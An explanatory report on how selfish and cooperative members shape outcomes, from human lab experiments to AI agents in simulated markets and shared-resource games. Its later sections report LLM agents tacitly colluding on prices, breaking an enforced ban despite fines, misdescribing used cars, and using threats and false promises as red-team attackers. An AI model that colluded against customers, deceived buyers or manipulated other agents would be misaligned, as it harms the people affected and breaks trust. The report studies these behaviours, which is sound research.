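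According to the abstract reprinted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013), people were substantially more willing to kill the mouse in both markets than when they decided alone. The price of a mouse's life also fell sharply in the larger market. Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm* reports that 76% of sellers in that market accepted €10 or less.

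Replacement might explain some of this. At most seven of the nine mice in the larger market could die, so if one seller refused to trade, a buyer might turn to another seller, whose mouse would die instead. But replacement can't explain the result in the two-person market, where either trader could save the mouse by refusing.

Some people refused under every arrangement. According to *Markets Tempt*, a commentary on the experiment, 22.2% of traders in the two-person market and 24.1% in the larger market never made a deal. When individuals chose from a list of prices, 27.1% refused even €50. These refusals may have had little effect in the larger market, because if a quarter of the nine sellers refuse, about seven are left, which is enough to supply all seven buyers.

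Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2014) dispute this in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*. One weakness of the experiment is that people in the individual condition made a single decision, while the pairs bargained repeatedly and so had several chances to give in. Someone with a 20% chance of giving in each round would have a 49% chance of giving in at least once in three rounds, even if the market had no effect on her values.

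Responsibility also differs between the conditions. Econlib (2013) quotes the phrase "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care" from the instructions for one condition. A deal takes two people, so each trader can put part of the blame on the other. That could make killing the mouse easier for people who value its life just as much as before. The experiment is better evidence that the setting changes people's behavior than that it changes their values.

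### Buyers who pay to avoid harm

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a market where firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more and reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many consumers and firms persistently avoided the harmful version, and the responsible product sold at a higher price. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Bartling and Weber, 2013) reports that this pattern generally held when more sellers competed or consumers had less information. People behaved slightly less fairly in the market than in comparable individual decisions.

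This doesn't contradict the replacement argument, because here the buyers could pay for a cleaner product. In the earlier example of two factories, making a unit cleanly cost £10 more. Each buyer willing to pay the extra £10 causes one unit to be made cleanly, whatever the other buyers do, and even a selfish factory owner has a reason to supply it.

Such a market does depend on its buyers' motives, and on how buyers act on those motives when they shop. A second study compared Switzerland with China. According to the Tinbergen Institute's abstract of a seminar on *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2014), participants in the two countries showed the same degree of social concern outside the market, but harmful production was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. A test of people's concern for others in private choices would therefore not have predicted this difference in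 how they traded.

### Forty-five versions of one question

Since results like these may depend on details of the design, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) collected 45 experiments from separate research teams, all testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results varied substantially more between designs than chance would explain, so one reasonable experiment can find a clear effect where another finds none. This is a reason for caution about the results on both the mice and the Swiss consumers.

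On average, competition made little difference. One of the teams reported in The Conversation (2023) that the winners of its contest, a number-guessing game, were as honest afterwards as people who had not competed. But the losers were less honest by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.34), which would make the average loser less honest than roughly 63% of the comparison group. The team suggests that being at a disadvantage may corrupt people more than competing does. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody had yet replicated the result.

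## Laboratory groups that mix selfish and cooperative people

In a *public goods game*, a whole group pays into a project and shares what it returns, whereas the traders in the previous section mostly divided gains between one buyer and one seller. Usually, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to contribute. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 tokens and earns the other three players 1.2 tokens in total.

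| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| None | – | 20 | 80 |

A selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do, so the game is a social dilemma. If the other three always gave everything, one player turning selfish would lower the total by only 12 tokens. The total usually falls much further because the other three don't keep giving.

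### How people respond to one another

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested how people's contributions depend on what others give. In a table, 44 students in Zurich wrote down how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to follow her table, for real money. They played only once, so nobody had a reason to build a reputation.

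Half of the students were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30%, were *free riders*, who always gave nothing. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Two followed no clear pattern, and the last student gave one token whatever the others did. With so few students, the share of free riders among similar people could be anywhere from about 18% to 44%.

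Cooperation tends to decay when selfish and cooperative people play together repeatedly. Suppose a free rider who gives nothing plays with three conditional cooperators, who each give 12 tokens in the first round and then match the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round. Each cooperator sees contributions of 12, 12 and 0, so she gives 8 tokens in the second round, 5.3 in the third and only 0.3 by the tenth. Contributions can fall even without a free rider. Fischbacher and colleagues found that most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average. If all four players gave 90% of that average, their contributions would fall from 12 tokens to 4.6 by the tenth round.

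Contributions here are strategic complements, like the shops' prices earlier, so good behaviour can spread too. If someone who always gave 20 tokens replaced the free rider, three players who matched the others exactly would raise their contributions towards 20. People who always give a lot seem to be rare. Of the 44 students, thirteen would give nothing whatever the others gave, and only one would give a fixed positive amount, which was a single token. If 30% of people are free riders, about three quarters of randomly formed groups of four contain at least one.

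*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collected results for 1,042 people who had played repeated public goods games. In the final round, 73% of them gave nothing. That is far more than the 30% who were free riders in Zurich, so many of those who gave nothing would probably have cooperated in groups with more cooperative members.

### When one selfish member is enough

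Fehr and Schmidt explain the collapse by assuming that some players dislike unequal results. Such a player's satisfaction is her own tokens, minus α times the amount by which others are ahead of her, minus β times the amount by which she is ahead of them, with each amount averaged over all the other players. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1. They also assume that α is at least as large as β, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead.

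Suppose the other three players each give 20 tokens. If the fourth also gives 20, she ends with 32. If she gives nothing, she ends with 44 but is 20 ahead of each of the others, so her satisfaction is 44 − 20β. She therefore contributes if β is above 0.6.

Suppose one of the other three members of her group is a free rider. If she contributes, she ends with 24 tokens, 20 fewer than the free rider, so her satisfaction is 24 − 6.7α. If she doesn't, she ends with 36, 20 more than each of the two who gave, so her satisfaction is 36 − 13.3β. She would prefer giving only if 13.3β exceeded 6.7α by more than 12. But α is at least as large as β, and β is below 1, so the difference is always less than 7. She therefore stops giving however much she dislikes inequality, and the other two contributors stop for the same reason.

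An altruist of the kind described earlier would have kept contributing. Giving a token costs her 0.6 and earns the others 1.2 in total, even if one of them is a free rider, so it is still worthwhile if she values other people's tokens at more than half of her own. A group of fair-minded people can therefore behave exactly like a group of altruists until a selfish member arrives, and then stop cooperating when altruists would not.

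### Letting members punish

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the same game with and without a second stage, in which players saw what each other group member had given and could pay to reduce that member's earnings. One punishment point cost a token and removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round, and larger punishments cost more per point. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, while others changed members every round. The contributions appeared on screen in a different order each round, so players couldn't track one another's past behaviour.

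| Average contribution out of 20 | Fixed groups, all rounds | Fixed groups, final round | Changing groups, all rounds | Changing groups, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| With punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave all 20 tokens in the final round with punishment. In the final round without punishment, 53% of these groups' players gave nothing. Even with punishment, two of the ten fixed groups averaged only 13.5 and 10.5 tokens in the final round.

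A selfish player would never punish anyone in the final round, because punishing costs tokens and brings nothing back. If everyone were selfish, and knew that everyone was, the punishment stage would make no difference. So the rule depends on some members having another motive, but it can work even when many don't. In the changing groups, 53% of players gave nothing in most of the rounds without punishment. When punishment was possible, persistent free riders like these gave 10 to 12 tokens more. This is fairly direct evidence that the rule is robust to members' motivations, since these people presumably hadn't become less selfish between the two halves of the experiment.

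Fehr and Schmidt's model also accounts for the punishment. Suppose each token spent on punishing removes five from its target, and one player in a group of four gives nothing while the others give 20 each. He then has 44 tokens and they have 24 each. If one contributor spends 5 tokens to remove 25 of his, both end up with 19. She will do this if her α is above 1.5. He would have had 32 by contributing, so he contributes if he expects her to punish him. One such person can be enough to make three selfish players give everything.

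To estimate how often this would happen, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a mix of preferences that fits how people behave in a bargaining game. They calculated that only 2.56% of random groups of four could sustain cooperation without punishment, compared with 61.1% with it. These figures depend on the assumed mix, and Fehr and Schmidt call the test "rather crude". But the same mix of people produces very different results under the two rules, which fits Camerer and Fehr's argument about influential minorities.

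Letting one player move first can have a similar effect without punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, suppose B sees A's choice before making her own, and copies it. A then gets 3 points by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so he cooperates even if he is selfish. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

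Competition shifts influence back to the selfish members. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, so most proposers offer between 40% and 50%. But if five responders compete to accept the same offer, refusing it achieves nothing if any of the others accepts. In one such experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the final round.

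### What punishment costs and who else can use it

Punishment destroys tokens, so contributions alone overstate its benefits. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players earned less with punishment than without it until the fourth round in fixed groups and until the ninth in changing groups. By the final round, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% in the fixed groups and 10% in the changing groups.

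A spiteful member can also use punishment. When everyone has contributed and has 32 tokens, she can spend 6 to remove 6.4 from each of the other three. Without the punishment stage, the most harm she could do was to keep her own tokens. Fehr and Gächter observed some punishment of people who had given more than average. Their questionnaire suggested several reasons, including mistakes, a wish to earn more than others, and revenge for punishment that players had received or expected.

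Fehr and Schmidt thought that the wish to be ahead would rarely lead anyone to punish a contributor. In their model, even if spending one token on punishment took five from the target, the punisher would have to value each token of her lead at three quarters of a token or more. They may be right about this motive, but people can also punish contributors out of revenge, which doesn't depend on how much they value being ahead. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter published results from the same kind of game in 16 cities around the world. In some of these cities, people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and punishment did little to raise contributions. The option to punish makes a group more robust to selfishness but less robust to spite and revenge, so whether it helps depends on whether selfishness is more common than those two motives.

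People can also come to prefer groups with sanctions. In an experiment published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, players chose each round between a group with no sanctions and a group whose members could punish or reward one another. Most started in the group without sanctions, but nearly all had moved to the other by the end. However, the first people to join the group with sanctions chose to do so, and they may have been unusually willing to cooperate or to punish. The same rules might work less well in a group that had them imposed.

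### Rules made for knaves

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, examined 50 experiments and found that incentives often *crowd out* good motives, meaning that an incentive achieves less than its effect on people's earnings would predict. The opposite, *crowding in*, also happens, but less often. Economists have usually assumed instead that a fine or bonus simply adds to whatever goodwill people already have. The finding also matters for Hume's maxim that a designer of governments should suppose everyone a knave, which is cautious only if a rule for knaves doesn't make other people behave worse.

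One of their examples is a public goods game that Irlenbusch and Ruchala ran with 192 German students, in which the highest contributor could win a bonus. The payoffs gave even selfish players a reason to contribute something.

| Bonus | Contribution predicted for selfish players | Actual average contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37 | 12 |
| Small | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| Large | 50 | 53 | 3 |

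As the bonus grew, players' good motives added less to their contributions. This doesn't count against Hume, because contributions were highest with the large bonus and would have fallen by only 3 units if every player had turned selfish, compared with 12 without a bonus. So an incentive can crowd out good motives and still leave the group contributing more and depending less on those motives. But if the bonus costs more than the extra contributions are worth, the group would do better to rely on goodwill.

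Some incentives make behaviour worse. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Perhaps the parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt that they were paying for the extra time. A selfish parent would not have felt guilty in the first place, so a fine could only make her more punctual. A much larger fine might have worked on everyone.

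Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a similar case in Boston. In December 2001, the city's fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before, and total sick days later rose from 6,432 to 13,431 a year. This is an anecdote with no comparison group, and the department also angered its staff by cancelling their holiday bonuses. But purely selfish firefighters would presumably have already been taking as much of the unlimited leave as they could.

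### Why incentives displace good motives

An incentive can reduce cooperation when it reveals something unwelcome about the person who sets it. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, an investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. Investors could threaten to fine trustees who returned less than a stated amount. For a given investment, trustees returned less when the investor threatened a fine, and more when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. A third of investors chose not to, and they earned 50% more than the rest. Part of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups, since investors chose for themselves whether to make the threat.

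People may also resent being controlled. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in 2006 by letting one player choose how much to give up for another's benefit, after the other player had the option to impose a small minimum. Most people gave less when the other player imposed the minimum than when he didn't. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times, and reported in 2012 that this reaction was real but usually too small to cancel the benefit of control.

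Whether control increases contributions depends on who is being controlled. Suppose generous people give 20 tokens when trusted but 12 when they face a minimum of 10. Selfish people give nothing when trusted and 10 under the minimum. The table gives the average contribution.

| Share of selfish people | No minimum | Minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 12 |
| 30% | 14 | 11.4 |
| 60% | 8 | 10.8 |
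| 100% | 0 | 10 |

In this example, trust does better until about 44% of people are selfish. The minimum is far more robust, since the average stays between 10 and 12 whatever the mix, but a group of mostly generous people contributes less under it than under trust. Hume's maxim is sensible here if nobody knows how many knaves there will be, or if a bad result would be a disaster. It is less so if a designer has good reason to expect few of them.

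Incentives can also change how people see a situation. A payment or fine may suggest to them that they are in something like a market, where self-interest is normal. In one experiment, people were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van when offered a small payment than when offered nothing, although a moderate payment made them more willing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes calculate that the presence of a payment, apart from the effect of its amount, lowered willingness by 27%. If so, a designer who assumes that people are selfish should probably pay them enough to outweigh this effect.

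The changes above could disappear when the incentive ends, but incentives may also affect which motives people acquire. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a model by Hwang and Bowles in which people tend to adopt whatever values seem common around them. When the state pays people to contribute, onlookers can't easily tell who would have contributed for nothing. Public-spirited people then seem rarer than they are, so fewer others copy them. In the model, this effect offsets part of the incentive's benefit and can exceed it. It would also change the motivations of many members together. The evidence for such lasting changes is thinner than for the changes above, because people are unlikely to form new values during a short experiment.

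The same review includes cases where an incentive strengthened good motives. Cárdenas had villagers in rural Colombia play a game about a shared resource much like the ones they used in real life. With no fine, they took 44% less than the amount that would have earned each of them the most. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than that amount, recalculated to include the fine. Raising the fine made almost no further difference. The villagers seem to have treated the fine, whatever its size, as a reminder that their choices affected one another.

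## AI agents in simulated markets

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simulated sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running estimate of how profitable each one is. They punished price cuts by charging low prices for a while, then gradually raised them again. Q-learning takes a long time to train, but Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that LLM agents reach high prices quickly. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave no hint that it should collude or avoid price wars. When the prompt repeated that long-run profit was the aim, profits came close to monopoly levels. When it instead mentioned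 that a lower price could sell more units, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Prices also stayed high when the researchers switched to GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

### When one seller is short-sighted

*Collusion* is coordination that benefits sellers at their customers' expense. It depends on how much the sellers care about the future, because a seller that undercuts a high price earns more now but less later. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a week at a high price and $6 a week if they compete. A seller that undercuts earns $15 for one week, and then both compete forever. Compared with keeping the high price, it gains $5 once and loses $4 in every later week. If it values each week at a fraction *d* of the week before, the later losses are worth 4*d*/(1 − *d*), which outweighs the $5 when *d* is above 5/9. Both sellers have to be this patient, or the high price won't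 last. If each notices a price cut only half the time, the threshold rises to 5/7.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents running on an open DeepSeek model. They told patient sellers to value each round at 95% of the round before, and short-sighted sellers to care only about the current round. Each unit cost $1 to supply, and a monopolist would have charged $1.92. The table gives averages over ten runs.

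| Two sellers | Price | Amount above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |

Making one seller short-sighted removed only about half of the extra markup, although in theory it should have ended the collusion altogether. In a typical run, the patient seller lowered its price to $1.65 and the short-sighted one charged $1.60. As with the greedy shops earlier, when one seller charges less, the other does best by charging less too. Customers were better off because the collusion was fragile enough that changing one seller's motives lowered both prices.

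Replacing a member changes the outcome only if the new member behaves differently. When Keppo and colleagues replaced one of the patient sellers with a smaller model of the same family, the price stayed 21% above the competitive level. When they used a Q-learning seller instead, prices never settled and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Hiding the rival's past prices from one of two patient sellers lowered the price to 7% above the competitive level, although this changes the seller's information rather than its motives.

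Adding sellers also weakened collusion, but less than Keppo and colleagues report. They put the final price of five patient sellers only 3% above the competitive price, using the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47. Under the experiment's demand formula, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31, so the agents' price of $1.51 was about 15% above the competitive level. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) also tested five sellers, using GPT-4 agents that chose quantities instead of prices. In all three runs, the four largest firms, which together held 95% of the market, produced less than they would have in the Nash equilibrium.

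High prices don't prove that the sellers are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a cartel exists only if each seller would answer a price cut with cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. Otherwise the agents may have misread the market, which calls for a different remedy. A new seller that discovers it can earn more by charging less should end the high prices if they came from a shared mistake, whereas a cartel would punish it by cutting prices in response.

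Fish and colleagues found some signs of punishment, since their agents tended to charge low prices for several rounds after a rival charged a low one. The researchers also rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars, and the agent then charged substantially more. So a worry about price wars can keep prices up, though this doesn't show how the rival would have responded to a price cut. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that optimised prompts can also make high prices steadier, and that this effect carries over to markets with different demand.

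### A written ban and an enforced one

In a *Cournot* market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a market with two firms and two products, which Lin and co-authors studied in 2024. Suppose one firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. With the demand Lin and co-authors used, both firms sell both products at about $63 in the Nash equilibrium, and each earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only the product it can make more cheaply and acts as a monopolist, the price is $70 and each earns $1,800.

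Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told every agent to maximise long-run profit, then compared three regimes. The first had no rule against collusion. In the second, the prompt banned restricting output or dividing up the products, and included a warning that someone might be monitoring production. In the third, a program enforced the ban by checking the public sales figures, and could warn, fine or suspend a firm. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Firms could regain good standing by selling both products again.

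The researchers scored each run from 0 (no more specialised or concentrated than the Nash equilibrium) to 4 (severe collusion). Each regime had 90 runs, split equally among three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
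| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban left the profits from collusion unchanged. In the example, dividing the market was still worth an extra $356 a round to each firm, and the ban's text also included an instruction to maximise the firm's own profit. A fine of 35% takes $630 of the $1,800 a firm earns by dividing the market and leaves $1,170, which is less than it would earn by competing. If the program catches the firm in more than about 56% of rounds, obeying the ban is more profitable, so even a selfish agent that doesn't care about the ban has a reason to obey it.

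Enforcement also made the result depend less on which models took part. Across the six pairs, the average score ranged from 2.40 to 3.60 under the written ban, but only from 1.53 to 2.07 under the enforced one.

Telling agents not to collude can work, but the effect varies too much between markets to rely on the instruction alone. When Keppo and colleagues gave it to two patient GPT-5-mini sellers, the price fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, barely more than cost. The effect was large, though they ran this only five times. In the Cournot market, the same model colluded more under the written ban. Perhaps sellers can obey more easily by lowering one price than by making more of a product that costs them more to produce, but neither experiment tested this.

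It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the program sent each firm a notice every round that gave its status and advised it to diversify, and no regime had the notices without the fines. The threat of fines alone did not stop firms from breaking the rules. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty.

The score also has a weakness, because it measures how the firms divide the market rather than what customers pay. Lin and co-authors often saw firms settle on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm does this with a different product, the price is about $57.50, which is lower than in the Nash equilibrium, yet the run would score as severe collusion. When the firms divide the market fully, the price is $70 and customers lose a third of their gains from trade. But the total gain, including profits,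 falls by only 3%, because each product now comes from the firm that makes it more cheaply.

### Cheats in a barter market

Members who cheat their trading partners are a different threat from sellers who overcharge. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, 18 agents traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that made two units, swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods and consumed those gained 4 points overall. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and give nothing back. Every agent was told in its prompt that it had no loyalty to others and should maximise its own total.

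After 50 rounds, the researchers added four hostile members, simple programs that always cheated. They added four more after 100 rounds and eight after 150, so 16 of the final 34 members were cheats. The table gives the average points an honest agent gained over 50 rounds under each set of rules.

| Rules | How they work | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
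| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a swap if both sides ask it to | 359 | 407 | +13% |
| Choice of partners | Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | −1% |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends bad traders | 318 | 319 | 0% |
| Talk only | Agents can send messages, as they can under all the rules | 318 | 283 | −11% |
| Contracts | Agents can sign deals with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | +6% |
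| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 283 | 256 | −10% |
| Court | Victims can pay to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | −8% |
| Private punishment | Agents can pay to reduce another's points | 189 | 160 | −15% |

Most of the differences in outcomes between the sets of rules existed before any cheats arrived. Even when nearly half the members were cheats, outcomes worsened by no more than 15% under any set of rules. Each agent could see how often every partner had cheated it, and that record was probably enough to limit the damage.

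Four of the seven formal rules did worse than talk alone from the start. Contracts slowed trading to 2,717 trades over the whole run, compared with 12,563 under talk alone, and agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due. The paper attributes the poor result of private punishment to agents leaving the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished anyone, the agents should have done about as well as with talk alone. Instead they gained 41% less in the first 50 rounds, so the option to punish seems to have done harm in itself.

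Mediation was free and made cheating impossible in any swap that both sides handed over to the mediator, but it divided the gains less equally than the regulator did. *CoopEval*, which supplied the design, had found both mediation and contracts effective in simpler games.

The researchers then tried to break mediation by replacing the simple cheats with hostile LLM agents, whose prompts they rewrote over six versions. The strongest attack reduced honest agents' total gains over the 200 rounds by 13.3%, from 1,556 points to 1,350. Honest agents gained less, 1,209 points, with talk alone against the simple cheats, but the researchers tested the improved attackers only against mediation.

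All of these figures come from a single run of each condition with one model, DeepSeek-V3. One early version of the attack raised honest agents' gains by 14%. The paper suggests that those attackers gave honest agents more chances to trade, but it is equally plausible that results vary this much by chance. If so, chance could also explain the loss under the strongest attack and the order of the rules in the middle of the table. The gap between mediation and private punishment is probably too large to be due to chance.

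### Price wars and misdescribed cars

Some AI sellers charge too little to stay in business. In Karten, Crow and Jin's *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five AI-run firms sold an identical product that cost them $1 a unit. Each customer compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest, and a firm that ran out of cash left permanently. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt within a simulated year, as did 67% of those on GPT 5.4. The survivors charged about three and a half times their cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm failed and the price settled at about twice the cost. The market was the same in each case, so the difference came from how each model set its prices.

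Karten and colleagues then prompted some firms to keep their price above cost and not to match rivals' price cuts. The number of these *stabilising* firms needed to prevent collapse depended on how many prices customers saw.

- When each customer saw only one firm's price, three stabilising firms out of five kept bankruptcies to between 13% and 20%.
- When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of Gemini and GPT firms still failed with three stabilising firms, and Gemini needed all five to bring this down to 7%.
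- When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five were stabilising.

The last result probably has little to do with motives. If all customers see every price, they can all buy from the cheapest firm and leave the other four with no sales. A firm with no sales pays $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5% of its cash, so its initial $500 lasts about 50 days. Most of the firms could fail this way even if none of them sold below cost.

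Whether stabilising firms are good for customers is also debatable. In the markets that stayed stable, prices were 1.45 to 2.69 times cost, lower than what surviving firms charged after a crash. But five firms with instructions not to undercut one another look a lot like a cartel, and the prompt treated as a solution here would count as a problem in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers also retrained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a stabilising firm. They began with markets of five retrained firms, then added markets where one or two of the five were ordinary. As training went on, survival among the ordinary firms rose from 0% to 68%. The training markets always had at least three retrained firms, so the experiment did not establish whether fewer would be enough. The markets lasted only 32 days, and a firm with $500 could survive that long without selling anything.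 The result shows that the ordinary firms lost money more slowly, but not that they would have lasted a year.

Karten and colleagues also simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers. One dishonest owner controlled several of the sellers and described poor cars as good ones. The owner's sellers all had the same aim, so this is a case of members' motives changing together. With three sellers, the owner took less than 5% of the market's revenue, and with nine it took 10% to 17%. Buyers limited their losses partly by buying less. Purchases fell from about ten a round to six, so honest sellers probably lost business too.

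When the owner controlled half the sellers, prompting the buyers to check each car's price and the seller's rating against the description cut the owner's share by about 30%. Retraining one buyer raised the proportion of dishonest listings it detected from 88% to 92%. Each setting in the main tests of both markets had only three runs, so small differences like this one mean little.

### Few sellers, few models and prompted motives

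The experiments on collusion and price wars had between two and five sellers, and one member matters most in markets this small. The markup halved when one of two sellers was short-sighted, but a single short-sighted seller among fifty might make no noticeable difference. The barter and car markets were larger, with up to 34 members, but each used only a few models.

Using different companies' models may not reduce collusion much. In *Institutional AI*, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the identical ones when there was no rule, perhaps because models from different companies learn from similar text. The Q-learning seller disrupted collusion because it worked completely differently. Real markets contain a wider mixture, and data from petrol stations suggest it matters whether all local competitors use pricing software.

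Almost all of the agents' motives in these markets came from prompts, so researchers could isolate a motive's effect by changing one sentence and nothing else. But a prompt only tells an agent to have a motive, and the agent may follow it loosely. An agent that acquired its aims in training might also keep them when its instructions or payoffs change, and some agents keep colluding after the incentive to do so is gone.

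Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the fines that enforce their ban only on firms instructed to maximise profit, and the ban might not work as well under a different prompt. A firm that wanted above all to ruin its rival could flood the market with equal amounts of both products, and a program that looks for specialisation and concentration might not flag it. Customers would benefit from the low prices until the rival closed.

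## AI agents that share a resource or face a social dilemma

The fishing lake described earlier has the same basic rules as GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and co-authors published in 2024. Five AI agents chose their catches each month and then discussed them, and most groups emptied the lake before the twelve months ended. Piatti and co-authors also had a newcomer that cared only about its own catch join four agents that had learned restraint. In the case they described, the newcomer overfished for the first few months, then cut back as the others discussed limits.

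*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that some later models can sustain the lake when no agent is greedy. Groups of four agents running on GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini kept fish in the lake for twelve rounds in every run. Four other models did worse, and Mistral-7B never lasted all twelve rounds.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a harder test, in which each of five agents needs 7 fish a round and starves once its savings run out. Even when the lake could supply 50 fish a round and the group needed only 35, all five agents avoided starvation for twelve rounds in just 52.5% of runs across eight mostly newer models.

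### One greedy member

Suppose three agents take 10 tons of fish a month from a lake and a fourth takes 25, and the fish that remain double before the next month. The lake starts with 100 tons and has 90 at the start of the second month, 70 at the start of the third and 30 at the start of the fourth, when the agents' catch empties it. The other three could save the lake by cutting their catches to 8 tons each, but the fourth agent would then take about three times as much as any of them.

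Kulshreshtha and colleagues made one of the four agents uncooperative in six ways, including open greed, threats, false promises and panic buying. With GPT-5-mini, the share of runs in which the lake lasted all twelve rounds fell from 100% to 20%, and each agent's average catch fell from 120 tons to 55. With GPT-4.1-mini, the lake never lasted twelve rounds. Agents that grabbed fish early or were openly greedy did the most damage, while an agent that only retaliated against overfishing did the least.

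This experiment changed more than the agent's motive. A separate model wrote several plans for the uncooperative agent, chose the one that scored best on measures such as gain and persuasiveness, and revised it after every round. The agent's prompt told it how much to catch and what to say. The system's health score fell from 100 to 16 with this full process, but only to about 51 when the researchers used a single plan without the checks and revisions. Much of the damage therefore came from better planning. The agent was also harder to persuade than GovSim's newcomer, because each revision of its plan had to keep the same basic tactic.

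### Altruists who starve and selfish agents who can't wait

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) changed the motives of whole groups. Ten agents shared a lake where fish grew back either slowly or quickly. Each agent started with a one-line strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" for a selfish agent. Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or half of each. The agents had to work out for themselves how their catches affected the stock. A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

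In the lake where fish stocks grew slowly, altruistic groups outlasted selfish ones with three larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o), while smaller models failed early whatever their motives. In the lake where stocks grew quickly, smaller models often lasted longer when they were selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved even though fish were plentiful.

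An altruist that understood the lake would have caught more, since starving helped nobody. Some of the altruists' strategies also included instructions on how to fish ("Fish moderately to maintain the ecosystem"), so the experiment changed their methods as well as their aims. The mix of motives mattered much less than the choice of model. In the fast-growing lake, the choice of model explained about 28% of the variation in survival time, and the mix of motives explained about 2%.

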